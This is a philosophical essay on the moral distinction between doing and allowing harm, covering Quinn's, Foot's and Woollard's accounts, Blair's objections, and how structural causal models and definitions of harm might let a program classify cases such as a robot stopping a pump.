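Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, defended the thesis that harmful action is harder to justify than harmful inaction. Because a person usually does many things while a harm comes about, Quinn focused on the agent's most direct contribution to it. One contribution is more direct than another if the other helps explain the harm only by explaining the first. When the mountain rescuer drives past Charlie, her driving explains his death only because it explains her failure to free him. That failure is her most direct contribution, and it is an inaction, so she allows his death. If she pushes the boulder onto him, her most direct contribution is an action, so she does the harm.

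Quinn's account handles the Sassan case, as *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* points out, because Sassan's most direct contribution is pulling the trigger, whatever Baxter would have done. But Quinn didn't explain what makes something an action. He described inaction as the absence of some kind of action that the agent might have performed. Bennett objected that this assumes we already know which ways of behaving are actions. For example, it doesn't explain why pushing the boulder isn't the absence of the action of leaving it where it is.

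Woollard suggests that the passive baseline can help here if we apply it to the fact about the agent instead of the harm. If Sassan had never existed, it would not be true that he pulled the trigger, so pulling it is an action. If he had instead made a daisy chain and left the shooting to Baxter, his most direct contribution would have been that he did not shoot Baxter, which would still have been true if he had never existed.

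Quinn also held that a person can kill without acting. In his example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you are on a train, going to save some people from drowning, when you notice a man tied to the tracks ahead. You could stop the train, but you don't, because you want it to take you to them. Quinn believed that you kill the man, since the train acts as your agent. If you had left it running for some other reason, and would not have minded somebody else stopping it, you would merely have allowed his death.

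In both versions you sit still and the train crushes the same man at the same moment. The only difference is what you want from the train, so the classification now depends on the agent's purpose, which Foot deliberately kept separate from the distinction between doing and allowing.

### The neighbour's furnace

Quinn objects to Foot with a case that Woollard calls *Freeze*. I have always refuelled my elderly neighbour's furnace before it went out. I made no promise to do this, but I mean to carry on. Then five friends who live far away need my help, and I can save them only by leaving at once. I go, and my neighbour freezes to death. Quinn thought that I clearly allow his death. But no harmful sequence was under way before I left, because the neighbour was not freezing or, in any familiar sense, in danger. Quinn added that if he was in danger, the danger consisted partly of what I might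 fail to do.

The philosopher Samuel Rickless replied that there was a threat all along. The weather was getting worse, the neighbour was vulnerable to cold and couldn't work the furnace himself, and I had been staving off the result. Woollard agrees, and adds that the harmful sequence need not have begun before the agent acts, as long as it is independent of what she does. A rescuer who knows that a boulder will fall on Charlie and drives past him several hours earlier still only allows him to die.

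This answers Freeze but doesn't explain why my failure to light the furnace isn't part of the sequence. One could stipulate that any fatal sequence that seems to arise from a failure to help is really the continuation of an earlier one, but Quinn had already pointed out that the distinction would then rest entirely on inaction. Because of this problem, Woollard calls Foot's account promising but incomplete.

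### Why "real causes" don't settle it

Woollard argues that the distinction between real causes and mere conditions doesn't help us decide whether conduct is part of a harmful sequence. We draw this distinction when we say that a spark caused a fire and treat the oxygen in the room as background. One reason she gives is that most theories of causation don't draw it. Some count as a cause any necessary part of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the effect, and others count anything the effect depended on. On both kinds of theory, which conditions we single out as the real causes depends on our interests. Only theories that trace a physical process from cause to effect make the difference a fact about the world, and an account of doing and allowing shouldn't have to assume that those theories are right.

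Ben Bronner has argued that prohibitions on causing a patient's death should use a narrower sense of "causing", in which an agent causes an outcome if and only if the agent's conduct counts as doing rather than allowing. This sense may be useful in medical ethics, but using it to define doing would be circular.

Woollard's other reason, which she takes from Bennett, is that people do and allow things that they don't cause. If I have promised not to sit down and I sit down, my sitting doesn't cause the promise to be broken. Sitting down just is breaking it, given that I promised. In general, *C* is a non-causal consequence of an agent's doing something if

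*C* follows from *Q* together with the fact that the agent does it, but from neither alone,

where *Q* is a contingent fact that doesn't entail any causal laws. Here *Q* is the fact that I promised, and *C* is the fact that the promise is broken.

Bennett applies the distinction between doing and allowing to consequences that aren't effects. A woman who reports people hiding from the Gestapo puts them in danger, while a woman who merely doesn't lie about where they are leaves them in danger. If the people are captured, that may be an effect of what the first woman did. But they are in danger even if nobody ever finds them, and the danger isn't a further event that her report causes. Given what the Gestapo want, her report is the last thing needed for them to be in danger. Since the distinction applies here, it can't be a distinction between causes and conditions, although it may well be the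 same idea applied more widely.

Requiring a chain of positive facts, or a transfer of energy from agent to victim, doesn't help either, because some clear cases of killing involve removing something, such as the net under a falling acrobat.

### Substantial facts

In *If This Is My Body*, Woollard (2013) treats sequences as made up of facts, and calls a fact substantial if it is by nature fit to be part of a sequence. The fact that a boulder is rolling down a hill is substantial, but the fact that no wall stands in its way is not, and is normally only a background condition. Her main rule is that positive facts, meaning facts that something is the case, are substantial, and that negative facts are not unless some further feature makes them so.

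An agent does a harm if and only if some fact about the agent's behaviour is part of the sequence leading to it. A relevant fact about behaviour is part of the sequence if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. The fact is substantial, or the situation makes it substantial relative to this particular harm.
2. The fact is not relevant to the harm solely through another fact that is neither.

If the agent's behaviour is relevant to the harm but no fact about it meets both conditions, the agent merely allows the harm. *Doing and Allowing Harm*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, frames the question as whether "an unbroken series of substantial facts" leads from the agent to the harm.

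A fact *F* is relevant to an upshot solely through another fact *G* if *F* would not be relevant were *G* not relevant. In Kick, if the vehicle had been too heavy for the rock to stop, neither the rock's absence nor the kick would have made a difference to the crash. So the kick, although a positive fact, is relevant solely through a negative one, and Agent allows the crash. Push meets both conditions because the push matters through the vehicle's rolling, which is a positive fact. Stayback fails the first condition because the relevant fact, that Agent did not put the rock in the vehicle's path, is negative.

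Woollard doesn't commit herself to an analysis of "positive", but offers Bennett's as reason to think one is possible. His measure can be applied to things as well as movements. A rock can be in the vehicle's path in only a few positions and out of the way in a great many, so its absence is a negative fact. The counting test therefore has a smaller role here. It is no longer used to count the movements that would lead to the upshot, so Baxter poses no problem for it, but the problem of how to measure the possibilities remains.

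The chain must also not run wholly through someone else's independent will or depend on a series of unlikely coincidences. In Bennett's example, a poisoner still does the harm when an unwitting servant delivers the poisoned food, because the chain passes through the servant's actions but not his will. Woollard adds that we happily say Elizabeth I killed Mary Queen of Scots, although a subordinate chose to carry out the order. She suggests that his will doesn't count as independent, since he killed Mary because Elizabeth had told him to.

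### What people take for granted

The case of the absent actor now needs explaining, because not turning up is a negative fact. Woollard's 2015 book, *Doing and Allowing Harm*, treats a negative fact as substantial if it is contrary to our normal presuppositions, the background assumptions that we take to be true. Blair (2015) describes how this works in a review of the book, *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*. We presuppose that actors turn up, so this actor's absence is substantial. It disappoints the audience through a positive fact, the cancellation of the performance, so he does the harm. The same idea covers a killer in an oxygen mask who switches on a device that sucks the oxygen out of his victim's house. The victim dies from a lack of oxygen, but we presuppose that houses contain oxygen, so its absence is also substantial.

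Blair objects that what people take for granted varies from place to place, while what counts as killing doesn't. In one of the book's examples, a woman fed up with car thieves removes the brake cable from her own car. A thief steals the car, can't brake on a steep hill and dies. If the missing cable is contrary to our presuppositions, she does the harm. But in a town where thefts and missing cables are common, and thieves know this and take the risk, the missing cable surprises nobody, so by this test she merely allows the death. Similarly, in a war zone where armies have for years used bombs that consume the surrounding oxygen, somebody who sets off another one and suffocates the people nearby would merely be allowing them to die.

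Freeze raises the opposite difficulty. A man who has always fired up his neighbour's furnace can be expected to come again, just as an actor can be expected to appear on opening night. If presuppositions are predictions, his failure to come is a substantial fact and he counts as killing the neighbour. Neither Quinn nor Woollard accepts that conclusion.

One could reply that presuppositions concern what people are entitled to rely on, not what they expect. An actor has normally agreed to appear, whereas Quinn stipulates that the helpful neighbour promised nothing. People are entitled to rely on having air to breathe, even where bombs often take it away. This reading gives the expected answer in most of these cases, though it is odd to say that a thief is entitled to brakes. But we would then need to know what the agent owed to others before we could say whether the agent did harm, and the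 doctrine was supposed to help explain such obligations.

### Missing rocks and missing blood

Blair's next objection starts like Push. Y's car stands on a slope above a large rock that would stop it. X pushes the car, and as it rolls it sets off a landslide that sweeps the rock away. The car carries Y over the cliff. Y's death depends on a negative fact, the absence of the rock, and the rock didn't belong to Y. Does that break the chain, so that X merely allows the death?

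The landslide would be an allowing if X's push were relevant to Y's death only through the missing rock, but Woollard pointed out, in correspondence that Blair reports, that it isn't. If somebody else had moved the rock at the last minute, Y's death would still have depended on the push, because the car would not otherwise have been rolling. So the landslide is a doing. The phone call that stops my accountant's payment to the village is an allowing. It too has positive effects, such as what the accountant types into his computer, but if the absence of the money had not depended on my call, the villagers' deaths would not have depended on the call either.

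Blair then applies the same test to a case in which Smith stabs Jones in the heart. Jones dies because no blood reaches his brain, which happens because none flows through the right ventricle. If that lack of flow had not depended on Smith, Jones's death would not have depended on him. By the test that made the phone call an allowing, Smith has merely allowed Jones to die. Treating a heart without blood flow as contrary to normal presuppositions would avoid this result, but then the classification of a stabbing would depend on how common stabbings are.

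This is the most serious of Blair's objections, because it concerns an ordinary killing rather than a contrived one. Woollard's 2013 article supports a better answer than the appeal to presuppositions. On her account, a negative fact about something that belongs to the victim counts as substantial relative to harm to that victim. She developed this rule for barriers, but Jones's blood clearly belongs to him, so its failure to flow would count as part of the sequence that kills him. The answer works less well for a deer. If only persons can have belongings, whether someone who stabs a deer kills it or lets it die would again depend on what people take for granted about deer.

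Blair's remaining objection returns to the case of the second assassin. Woollard doesn't require the agent's conduct to be necessary for the harm, but she does require it to make some difference to how the harm came about. Suppose a vase beside me topples off a table while I sit and watch. I didn't move, and I didn't catch it. The relevant fact is that I didn't catch it, because the next link in the chain, that nothing was between the vase and the floor, depends on that fact. I could have moved and still left nothing in the vase's way.

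Suppose that I shoot Smith, and that Jones has rigged my gun to fire by remote control at the same moment if I decide not to. The bullet would have left the barrel anyway, so that link doesn't depend on my firing. Woollard replied that any sequence contains finer links. My finger moves, it presses the trigger and the trigger slides back, and at least one of these links will depend on me. Blair answers that the backup can reproduce every link we describe, however fine. In principle he seems right, though a perfect backup would have to bend my finger as well. If we assume in the comparison that the backup stays inactive, as Richens and colleagues did with Eve and the golf clubs, the link depends on me again, but then we need a reason for holding the backup fixed and not some other fact.

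### Whose body it is

Foot thought the distinction between doing and allowing harm matters because doing harm violates a right against interference, while allowing it violates at most a weaker right to aid. Quinn tried to show why the right against interference should be stronger. Suppose killing were no harder to justify than letting die. A man trapped on a road could then object to our driving over him only if he stood to lose more than others stood to gain. But in that case the balance of losses and gains would already forbid it, so his objection would add nothing. Quinn concluded that the man's body would then seem to belong to the human community rather than to him, to be used in the community's best overall interest.

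Howard-Snyder replied that this shows at most that people need some special protection, not that they need protection against being harmed by what others do. We could just as well give precedence to rights over the upper half of the body, or to the rights of children. Those divisions seem arbitrary, but Quinn hadn't explained why his own was any better.

Woollard's analysis is meant to fill this gap. She begins with an observation by the philosopher Frances Kamm. If I swerve into a tree to avoid running into a pedestrian, my effort prevents me from imposing on him. If I have to swerve into a tree to save his life from some other danger, he is imposing on me. Woollard distinguishes these as two kinds of imposition:

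- *Causal imposition*: a chain of substantial facts leads from an agent's behaviour to an effect on something that belongs to the victim.
- *Normative imposition*: morality requires an agent to make some substantial fact about the agent's own body or resources hold for the sake of somebody else.

Doing harm imposes causally on the victim, because an unbroken chain connects the agent's conduct to something that belongs to the victim. When an agent merely allows harm, every such chain ends in a negative fact about the agent's behaviour or resources. A duty to prevent harm imposes normatively on the agent, because it requires some positive fact to be true, such as that the agent's car is in the path of the boulder, whereas a duty not to do harm usually doesn't.

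The other half of the argument is about what it means for something to belong to a person. Woollard means less by this than legal ownership. A car I have rented belongs to me for now, although I can't sell it. But I must have some authority over how it is used. The car wouldn't be mine if other people could take it apart whenever they needed to, or if I had to hand it over whenever somebody else could do more good with it. So belonging requires protection against both kinds of imposition. My authority doesn't extend further. For example, you don't infringe my authority over my body if you stand beside me with a spare umbrella while I get soaked in a rainstorm.

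The doctrine of doing and allowing says that doing harm is normally forbidden, because people are protected against causal imposition, and that allowing harm is often permitted, because they are protected against normative imposition. In Woollard's example, Bob will die of a snakebite unless he reaches a hospital. He needn't park his car in front of a boulder to save Victor if the delay would kill Bob, but he may not push a boulder onto Victor to clear the road. Woollard argues that someone who rejects the doctrine has to say that nothing really belongs to anyone, not even a person's own body.

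Bennett's question about duals applies here too. Why not replace belonging with another relation, belonging\*, that protects me equally against harm people do to my body and harm they allow? Woollard replies that everyone else would then have to put their bodies at my service whenever I was in danger, and I would have to do the same for them. My authority over my body would extend to theirs, and nobody would be free to use their own.

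She also grants that the protection has exceptions. People may speak to me although this makes my eardrums vibrate, and I may have to drive a stranger to hospital after a heart attack even if my car suffers for it. But the exceptions must be limited, or I no longer have any real authority. The protections also can't explain every case, because most people think it worse to destroy a rare tree than to let one die, even though a tree owns nothing. Woollard's explanation is that losing the tree is bad. An agent's protection against normative imposition can outweigh that badness when saving the tree would demand a lot of the agent, but not when the agent destroys it. She adds that we may destroy one rare tree to save several others, but may not treat people this way.

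The argument is conditional, as Woollard says, and she leaves open why our bodies belong to us. It also supports having some line between doing and allowing more strongly than it supports her own version. Blair thinks it is the most convincing part of the book, but adds that it seems compatible with other analyses of the distinction. Woollard also gives up Bennett's ban on moral terms, since on her account the same behaviour may be a doing or an allowing depending on what belongs to whom. She thinks this is right, because she sees the distinction as fundamentally about intruding on other people.

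### The pump before any rule about barriers

In version A of the pump case, the robot stops working the pump and the water rises. This is close to Freeze. The robot had been holding off water that would otherwise have drowned the worker. On Foot's account, the robot forbears to prevent the flooding. On Quinn's, its most direct contribution to the death is an inaction. On Woollard's, the relevant fact is that the robot is no longer pumping, which is a negative fact. So on all three accounts the robot allows the death.

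Under this test, it doesn't matter whether the pumping was a routine that the robot had to cancel. Cancelling it is an action, but it matters only because it means the robot isn't pumping. That detail changed the verdict under both the passive baseline and the count of actions.

In versions B and C, the robot switches the pump off. If the pump had been too weak to keep the water down, switching it off would have made no difference. By the "solely" test, the switching off is therefore relevant solely through a negative fact, that nothing is holding the water back. Foot would classify it as enabling, while Quinn would classify it as a doing because it is an action, although he thought that some withdrawals of aid might need special amendments, which he never supplied.

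Version D differs only in that the robot removes the pump earlier, while the shaft is still dry. The slogan about threats gives no clear answer here, because the water hasn't arrived and the robot doesn't send it. But asking what the drowning sequence consists of gives the same answer as in version B.

| Account | A: stops pumping | B: switches off its own pump | C: switches off the worker's pump | D: removes its pump before the water comes |
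|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foot's four relations | allowing | allowing | allowing | allowing |
| Quinn's most direct contribution | allowing | doing | doing | doing |
| Woollard's substantial facts, with no exception for missing barriers | allowing | allowing | allowing | allowing |

Quinn's row matches the passive baseline applied at the moment of withdrawal. Foot's and Woollard's rows match the baseline on which the robot never existed, but for a different reason. On their tests, the robot allows the death because the water kills the worker and the robot isn't part of that sequence.

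A planning model may record only whether the pump is running or stopped. The pump then has one way of running and one way of not running, so Bennett's measure can't be used to tell which fact is positive. The modeller has to mark the positive fact by hand or describe the pump in more detail.

Presuppositions could also overturn every verdict in Woollard's row. A worker at the bottom of a shaft takes it for granted that a pump that has run for hours will keep running. If that makes its stopping a substantial fact, the robot does harm when it switches the pump off. It may also do harm in version A, since the worker was counting on the robot's arm just as much as he would have counted on a machine.

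## Representing the harmful sequence in a causal model

Woollard's test depends on which facts belong to the sequence that leads to the harm. A structural causal model records what depends on what, so a program can follow the dependencies from the agent's conduct to the harm. But it will find a chain in Push, Stayback and Kick alike, so the existence of a chain doesn't distinguish these cases.

### Three cases, one pattern

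We can extend the earlier equations for Push and Stayback to Kick by letting *K* stand for Agent's kicking the rock away. As before, *P* is his push, *I* his interposing the rock, *R* the vehicle's rolling, *B* a rock's blocking its path and *S* the crash. In all three cases *S* = *R* and not *B*. The other equations are these:

| Case | Rolling | Blocked | Agent's conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | *R* = *P* | *B* = 0 | *P* = 1 |
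| Stayback | *R* = 1 | *B* = *I* | *I* = 0 |
| Kick | *R* = 1 | *B* = not *K* | *K* = 1 |

Every row gives *S* = 1. Setting *K* to 0 saves the vehicle, as setting *P* to 0 or *I* to 1 did, so the crash depends on Agent's conduct in all three cases.

Agent's variable is 0 in Stayback only because of how we defined it, though a program might treat the 0 as the sign of an omission and so distinguish Stayback from Kick. We could just as well have used a variable *N*, meaning that Agent does not interpose the rock. Then *N* = 1 and *B* = not *N*, which is Kick's equation with a different variable name.

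We can remove the difference between Kick and Push in the same way. Let *C* mean that the path is clear, so that *S* = *R* and *C*. In Push, *C* = 1 and *R* = *P*. In Kick, *R* = 1 and *C* = *K*. Swapping the names *R* and *C* turns each case into the other. The equations represent that a crash needs a rolling vehicle and a clear path, and that Agent supplied one of the two. They don't represent that the vehicle is a thing that travels to the cliff and hits the ground, while the clear path is only the absence of an obstacle.

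A more elaborate definition of causation doesn't by itself separate doing harm from allowing it. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) turns a causal model into a game in which agents choose the values of their own variables. Using Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of causation, it shows that a group's choices caused an outcome if and only if the group had a strategy to avoid it while everyone else acted as the model prescribes. Agent had such a strategy in both Push and Stayback, so a program that looks for causes in this sense will identify Agent's conduct as a cause in both cases.

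### Production and dependence

The philosopher Ned Hall argues that we use "cause" for two different relations. One event depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. One event produces another if a chain of events, continuous in space and time, leads from the first to the second. Both relations hold in Push. Sassan's shot, by contrast, produces Victor's death, but the death doesn't depend on the shot, because Baxter would have fired otherwise. In Stayback, the crash depends on Agent's leaving the rock where it is, but leaving it there produces nothing.

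This split is close to Foot's grouping. An agent who initiates or sustains a harmful sequence helps produce the harm, whereas the harm only depends on an agent who enables the sequence or forbears to prevent it.

Enabling usually has the structure that philosophers call double prevention, in which someone prevents something that would have prevented the outcome. McGrath (2002), in *Causation in Metaphysics and Moral Theory*, takes an example from David Lewis. Billiard ball A is rolling towards ball B, and ball C is on course to knock A aside. Ball D deflects C, so A hits B and B moves. B's movement depends on D's, but no chain of contact runs from D to B. Kick has the same structure, with the rock in place of C.

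The philosophers of science Wesley Salmon and Phil Dowe developed process theories, which try to say what physically connects a cause to its effect. Salmon first proposed that a genuine causal process can carry a mark. A scratch on a rolling ball travels with it, but a white spot of light moving along a wall turns red only where you hold red glass against the wall, so the spot is not a causal process. Dowe proposed that a causal process is an object carrying a conserved quantity, such as energy or momentum, and that two processes interact when they exchange some of it.

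In Push, Agent's hands give the vehicle momentum, and it rolls over the edge. Gravity supplies most of the energy that smashes the vehicle, but Dowe's theory requires only a connection. In Kick, the momentum from Agent's foot goes into the rock and never reaches the vehicle. So there seems to be a physical asymmetry between the cases that the equations don't capture.

### Omissions

A drawback of process theories is that they imply omissions cause nothing. When a person fails to water a plant, for example, nothing passes from the person to the plant.

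McGrath presents this as one side of a dilemma. Barry promises to water Alice's plant and doesn't, and the plant dies. Carlos, who lives in Australia and has never heard of the plant, doesn't water it either. According to common sense, only Barry's omission is a cause. If causing requires a physical connection, neither omission is a cause. If dependence is enough, both are, since the plant would also have lived had Carlos watered it. Lewis accepted that both are causes and said that we don't mention most such causes because there is no point. McGrath replies that people sincerely deny that Carlos's omission was a cause, rather than just leaving it unmentioned.

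McGrath proposes that an omission causes an event if it would have been *normal*, by some standard in force, for the missing act to prevent the event. The standard may come from a promise, from the function of a thing, such as a clock or a heart, or from mere regularity. Larry always lies, so nobody expects him to water the plant as he promised, but his omission is still a cause because the practice of promising sets a standard. A rule that the omission must breach a moral duty would be too narrow. An alarm clock has no duties, but its failure to ring can make someone late. A hit man has no moral duty to shoot Mr Big, but his not shooting him is a cause of Mr Big's boarding a plane.

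If ten people stand on the slope in Stayback, each with a suitable rock, the crash depends on each one's failure to act, so a modeller may want a way to choose which omissions get a variable. McGrath's proposal would be a poor way to choose. It would leave out a stranger with no duty, function or habit of stopping vehicles, but he still allows the crash if he could easily have stopped it.

### The trigger

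The most serious obstacle to defining doing as production comes from the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer, who calls it causation by disconnection. In a common kind of gun, a coiled spring is ready to drive the mechanism that fires the bullet, and a catch called the sear holds the spring back. Pulling the trigger moves the sear out of the way. Let *T* stand for pulling the trigger, *E* for the sear's being engaged, *L* for the spring's being under load and *F* for the gun's firing:

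*E* = not *T*
*F* = *L* and not *E*

These are the equations for Kick. The shooter removes an obstacle, the sear, and the energy that drives the bullet comes from the gun, not the finger. If doing harm requires a transfer of energy from agent to victim, someone who shoots his neighbour merely allows him to be shot. Woollard therefore treats the sear like the net under the falling acrobat, as something whose absence can be part of a sequence.

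A gun could be designed so that, unlike in ordinary guns, the trigger pushes directly on the part that fires the bullet. It would be absurd to say that murderers who used this gun killed their victims while murderers who used an ordinary gun let theirs die.

McGrath applies the point about the gun to the wound as well. Like the knife in Blair's stabbing, a bullet through the heart kills by stopping the flow of blood that was preventing death. If Bert shoves Alice off a balance beam, he ends the balancing that was keeping her up. McGrath can't find a similar description of a cue ball that knocks another ball into a pocket, but she thinks one exists for nearly every case of moral interest.

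She concludes that the categories overlap. An agent *makes* an outcome occur by causing it through a connection, and *allows* it by causing it through an omission or a disconnection. One act can do both, and she counts an ordinary shooting as an example. The remaining contrast is between making a harm occur and merely allowing it, which means allowing it without any connection.

McGrath thinks this difference has no moral weight. In her test case, Jim will be electrocuted unless he presses either a red or a green button. In one version, the red button drops a stone on Harry and pays Jim $10, while the green button does nothing. In the other version, a stone is already falling, the green button raises a screen that would protect Harry, and the red button only pays the $10. Jim presses red in both, and Harry gets the same bruise. She finds the two choices equally bad.

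A defender of the doctrine of doing and allowing can agree with McGrath about Jim, because ten dollars may be too little to justify either doing or allowing the harm. The example doesn't test cases in which the cost is large enough to justify allowing a harm but not doing it. McGrath also explains "connection" mostly by examples and leaves open whether it consists in contiguity, the transfer of a mark or something else. Readers can recognise her examples without a definition, but a program would need an explicit criterion to identify the connection inside the gun.

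### Marking links and values

A modeller can add the information that the equations lack. One addition is a mark on each link. McGrath's diagrams use an arrow where one event causes another by connection and a line ending in a dot where one event prevents another. Another addition is a mark on each value, saying whether it stands for an event or an absence, so that renaming a variable can't turn an absence into an event. (Some modellers also rank values by how normal they are.) With both marks in place, "part of the sequence" becomes a search for a path:

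```
doing:     some path from the agent's conduct to the upshot
           passes only through events and producing links
allowing:  the upshot depends on the agent's conduct,
           but there is no such path
```

In Push, a path of the right kind runs from the push to the rolling to the crash. Stayback has no such path because the agent's conduct is an absence. In Kick, the only path runs through the missing rock. Sassan's shot has a producing path to Victor's death, so it counts as a doing regardless of what Baxter would have done.

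Whether a causal model classes a shooting as killing or as allowing a death depends on how much detail the modeller includes. If the model has a variable for the sear, the catch that holds back the hammer, the path from trigger to bullet runs through the sear's absence, and the shooter allows the death. If the model leaves the sear out and draws one producing link from trigger to bullet, he kills. We could require the modeller to treat any working device as a single link. But somebody who holds a boulder back with a peg and later pulls out the peg has built a device much like a gun, and the physics is nearly the same if he instead pulls out a rock that happened to be holding the boulder. So a person has to decide what counts as a device.

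### The verbs "cause", "enable" and "prevent"

We might avoid marking every link by looking at what the person or thing affected was able to do. Cao, Geiger and colleagues, in *A Semantics for Causing, Enabling, and Preventing Verbs Using Structural Causal Models*, define three concepts for sentences such as "the storm warning prevented Juan from visiting his family". An event *X* affects a patient, here Juan, and the question is whether he brings about some event *Z*. The model has a separate set of variables for each time step and marks which ones are the patient's own actions. The patient *can* bring about *Z* if some sequence of actions would lead to *Z* and another would not. Then:

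- *X* **causes** the patient to bring about *Z* if *X* and *Z* both happen, the patient would have acted differently without *X* and *Z* would not have happened, but the actions the patient actually took would have led to *Z* even without *X*.
- *X* **enables** the patient to bring about *Z* if *X* happens and the patient can bring about *Z*, but could not have done so without *X*.
- *X* **prevents** the patient from bringing about *Z* if *X* happens and the patient can't bring about *Z*, but could have done so without *X*.

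Cao and colleagues tested these definitions on nine verbs: cause, get and make; enable, let and allow; prevent, stop and block. They made seven short videos of a farmer standing in a hallway with an apple at one end and a banana at the other. A rock may block the way to the apple at the start, and a wizard may cast a spell that adds or removes it. The farmer prefers one fruit or the other. Eighty native English speakers took part, and the researchers excluded eight who failed an attention check. For every video, each person read sentences with the same four verbs, such as "the absence of the rock allowed the farmer to reach the apple", and marked each sentence accurate or inaccurate.

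The definitions made three predictions that conflicted with earlier theories, and the results supported all three. People accepted sentences in which the cause was an absence and the wizard did nothing, contrary to the theories of Dowe and Salmon. They accepted that the rock's absence allowed the farmer to reach the apple even when he went for the banana instead. They also accepted that a rock prevented him from reaching the apple even when he preferred the banana and would not have gone for the apple.

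Hardly anyone accepted a verb when its matching definition was false, and people often, but not always, accepted it when the definition was true. Cao and colleagues offer several explanations, including that people use stricter meanings or draw extra inferences from what a speaker chose to say.

When no rock ever appeared and the farmer reached the apple, a significant share of participants accepted both the causing verbs and the enabling verbs. Taken literally, the definitions don't allow both if *X* can only happen or not happen, because causing requires that the farmer's actual steps would have taken him to the apple even with the rock there, and enabling requires that no steps would have. The participants' answers fit McGrath's overlapping categories better.

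Cao and colleagues apply the definitions only to patients that are agents with mental states, so the definitions don't cover a vehicle, or a trapped worker who can do nothing about the water. But we can stretch them by counting rolling as the vehicle's action. In Push, the vehicle would not have rolled without Agent, but if it had rolled anyway it would have crashed. So the push causes the crash and doesn't enable it. In Kick, rolling would not have been enough for a crash while the rock was there, so the kick enables the crash and doesn't cause it. Stayback gives the same answer as Kick, so the results match Foot's grouping exactly.

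The stretched definitions succeed because we marked *R* as the vehicle's action. If we instead mark *C*, the rock's getting out of the way, as an action of the rock, the kick causes the crash and the push merely enables it. The equations allow either choice, and we reject the second because we know what rocks and vehicles are. The definitions also give different results for the two models of the gun. Pulling the trigger causes the death if the patient is the bullet and its action is flying, but enables the gun to fire if the patient is the spring and its action is straining against the sear.

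### Harm as a loss that somebody caused

Another approach uses a causal model to define harm directly. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, give each outcome a utility for the person affected and add a default utility, a level below which an outcome can count as harmful. A choice *x*, compared with an alternative *x*′, harms the person if two conditions hold:

1. The utility of the actual outcome is below the default.
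2. Choosing *x* rather than *x*′ caused the actual outcome rather than some better one.

The second condition uses a version of Halpern's definition of causation. We change *x* to *x*′ and may hold any other variables fixed at their actual values. The condition is met if some choice of variables to hold fixed leads to a better outcome.

Holding variables fixed handles cases where a backup cause would have produced the same outcome. In one example, Batman dies of a heart attack just before a cannonball hits him. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him, so a simple comparison finds no harm. The model has a variable for whether the cannonball kills him, and its actual value is 0 because he was already dead. If we hold it at 0 and remove the heart attack, he lives. So the heart attack harmed him, and by the same reasoning Sassan harms Victor even if Baxter would have fired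 at the same instant. *Counterfactual harm* gets such results by selecting causal paths. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeller too much freedom, and their own definition has a fixed rule for which variables may be held fixed.

They add a stricter notion of harm for cases in which the alternative would have been worse. A self-driving car is eight seconds from hitting a stationary car, and its driver, Bob, would need ten seconds to take control. The car steers into the safety fence, injuring Bob less badly than a collision would have. If we hold fixed that no collision happened and remove the swerve, Bob is unhurt, so the swerve harmed him. But it didn't *strictly* harm him, because with nothing held fixed he would have been worse off without it. Bob says that if the car had alerted him, he would have driven round the obstacle. Adding that option to the model makes the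 swerve strictly harmful, so the dispute is about which options the car had.

The default utility separates harming from failing to benefit, much as the default action did for the friend and the shop clerk with the golf clubs. Beckers and colleagues give the example that not tipping harms a waiter in the United States, where he can count on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects them. They give no general method for choosing the default, and see this flexibility as an advantage because it helps clarify what people disagree about.

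Beckers and colleagues define the default as an outcome, not an action, so an expected action can still be harmful. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare allergic reaction that is worse than the illness. Beckers and colleagues take the patient being well as the default and conclude that the doctor harmed the patient. The doctor did no harm by Richens and colleagues' measure if following the guidelines is the default action.

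For the same reason, their definition can't serve as a test of doing and allowing. Suppose a vandal set the vehicle in Stayback rolling while a man was asleep inside, and the man dies. Both the vandal's act and Agent's failure to put the rock in the vehicle's way caused his death in the required sense. If the default is that he stays alive, both of them harmed him. If the default is that he dies, because the vehicle was already rolling, neither did. No single default for his situation separates the vandal from Agent. The default *action* in *Counterfactual harm* can separate them, because each agent has their own.

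Deciding whether something is an actual cause under this definition is DP-complete, so it is at least as hard as the co-NP-complete check that Lindner and colleagues proposed for plans. But Beckers and colleagues expect the models that people need in practice to be small enough to check every possibility.

### Which parts of Woollard's account a program can compute

Under Woollard's condition, conduct must not be relevant *solely* through a fact such as a missing rock. This translates well into interventions, where we hold that fact's variable at its actual value and vary the conduct. In Kick, when we hold *B* at 0, the vehicle crashes whether or not Agent kicks, so the kick matters solely through the absence of the rock.

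Blair's landslide was a harder case because the pushed car itself gets rid of the rock. The equations are *R* = *P*, *B* = not *R*, and *S* = *R* and not *B*. If we hold *B* at 0, so the rock is gone, and set *P* to 0, so there is no push, then *R* = 0 and the car is safe. The push still matters when the rock is already gone, so it isn't relevant solely through the rock's absence. Woollard gave Blair the same answer, and a program can now derive it from the equations.

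In Push, however, the push matters only through the rolling. Holding *R* at 1 makes the push irrelevant, just as holding *B* at 0 makes the kick irrelevant. We can use the calculation to identify the fact that the agent's influence passes through, but not to determine whether that fact is fit to be part of a sequence.

| Part of Woollard's account | What a program needs |
|---|---|
| The conduct is relevant to the harm | The equations, and interventions that hold backups at their actual values |
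| The conduct is relevant solely through a given fact | The equations, and an intervention that holds that fact fixed |
| A fact is positive | A label, or a model detailed enough to measure the possibilities |
| An absence is contrary to what people take for granted | A label |
| A thing belongs to the victim | A label |
| The chain runs wholly through someone else's independent will | A label saying whose decisions are independent |

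The pump case needs a variable for the pump at each time step, because in version D the robot acts before the water arrives. Let *W* = 1 mean that water is coming in at a given step, and *M* = 1 that the pump is running then. The worker drowns if *W* = 1 and *M* = 0. In version A, *M* depends on whether the robot works the pump. In versions B and C, it depends on whether the robot has switched the pump off, and in version D on whether the robot has removed it. In all four versions, the robot affects the outcome only through *M*. If we label a running pump as a positive fact and a pump that isn't running as an absence, with no other labels, we get the earlier result that the robot allows the death every time. Versions B and C so far have the same equations, values and labels, so a program can distinguish them only if its input includes whose pump it is.

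## Classifying the removal of a barrier

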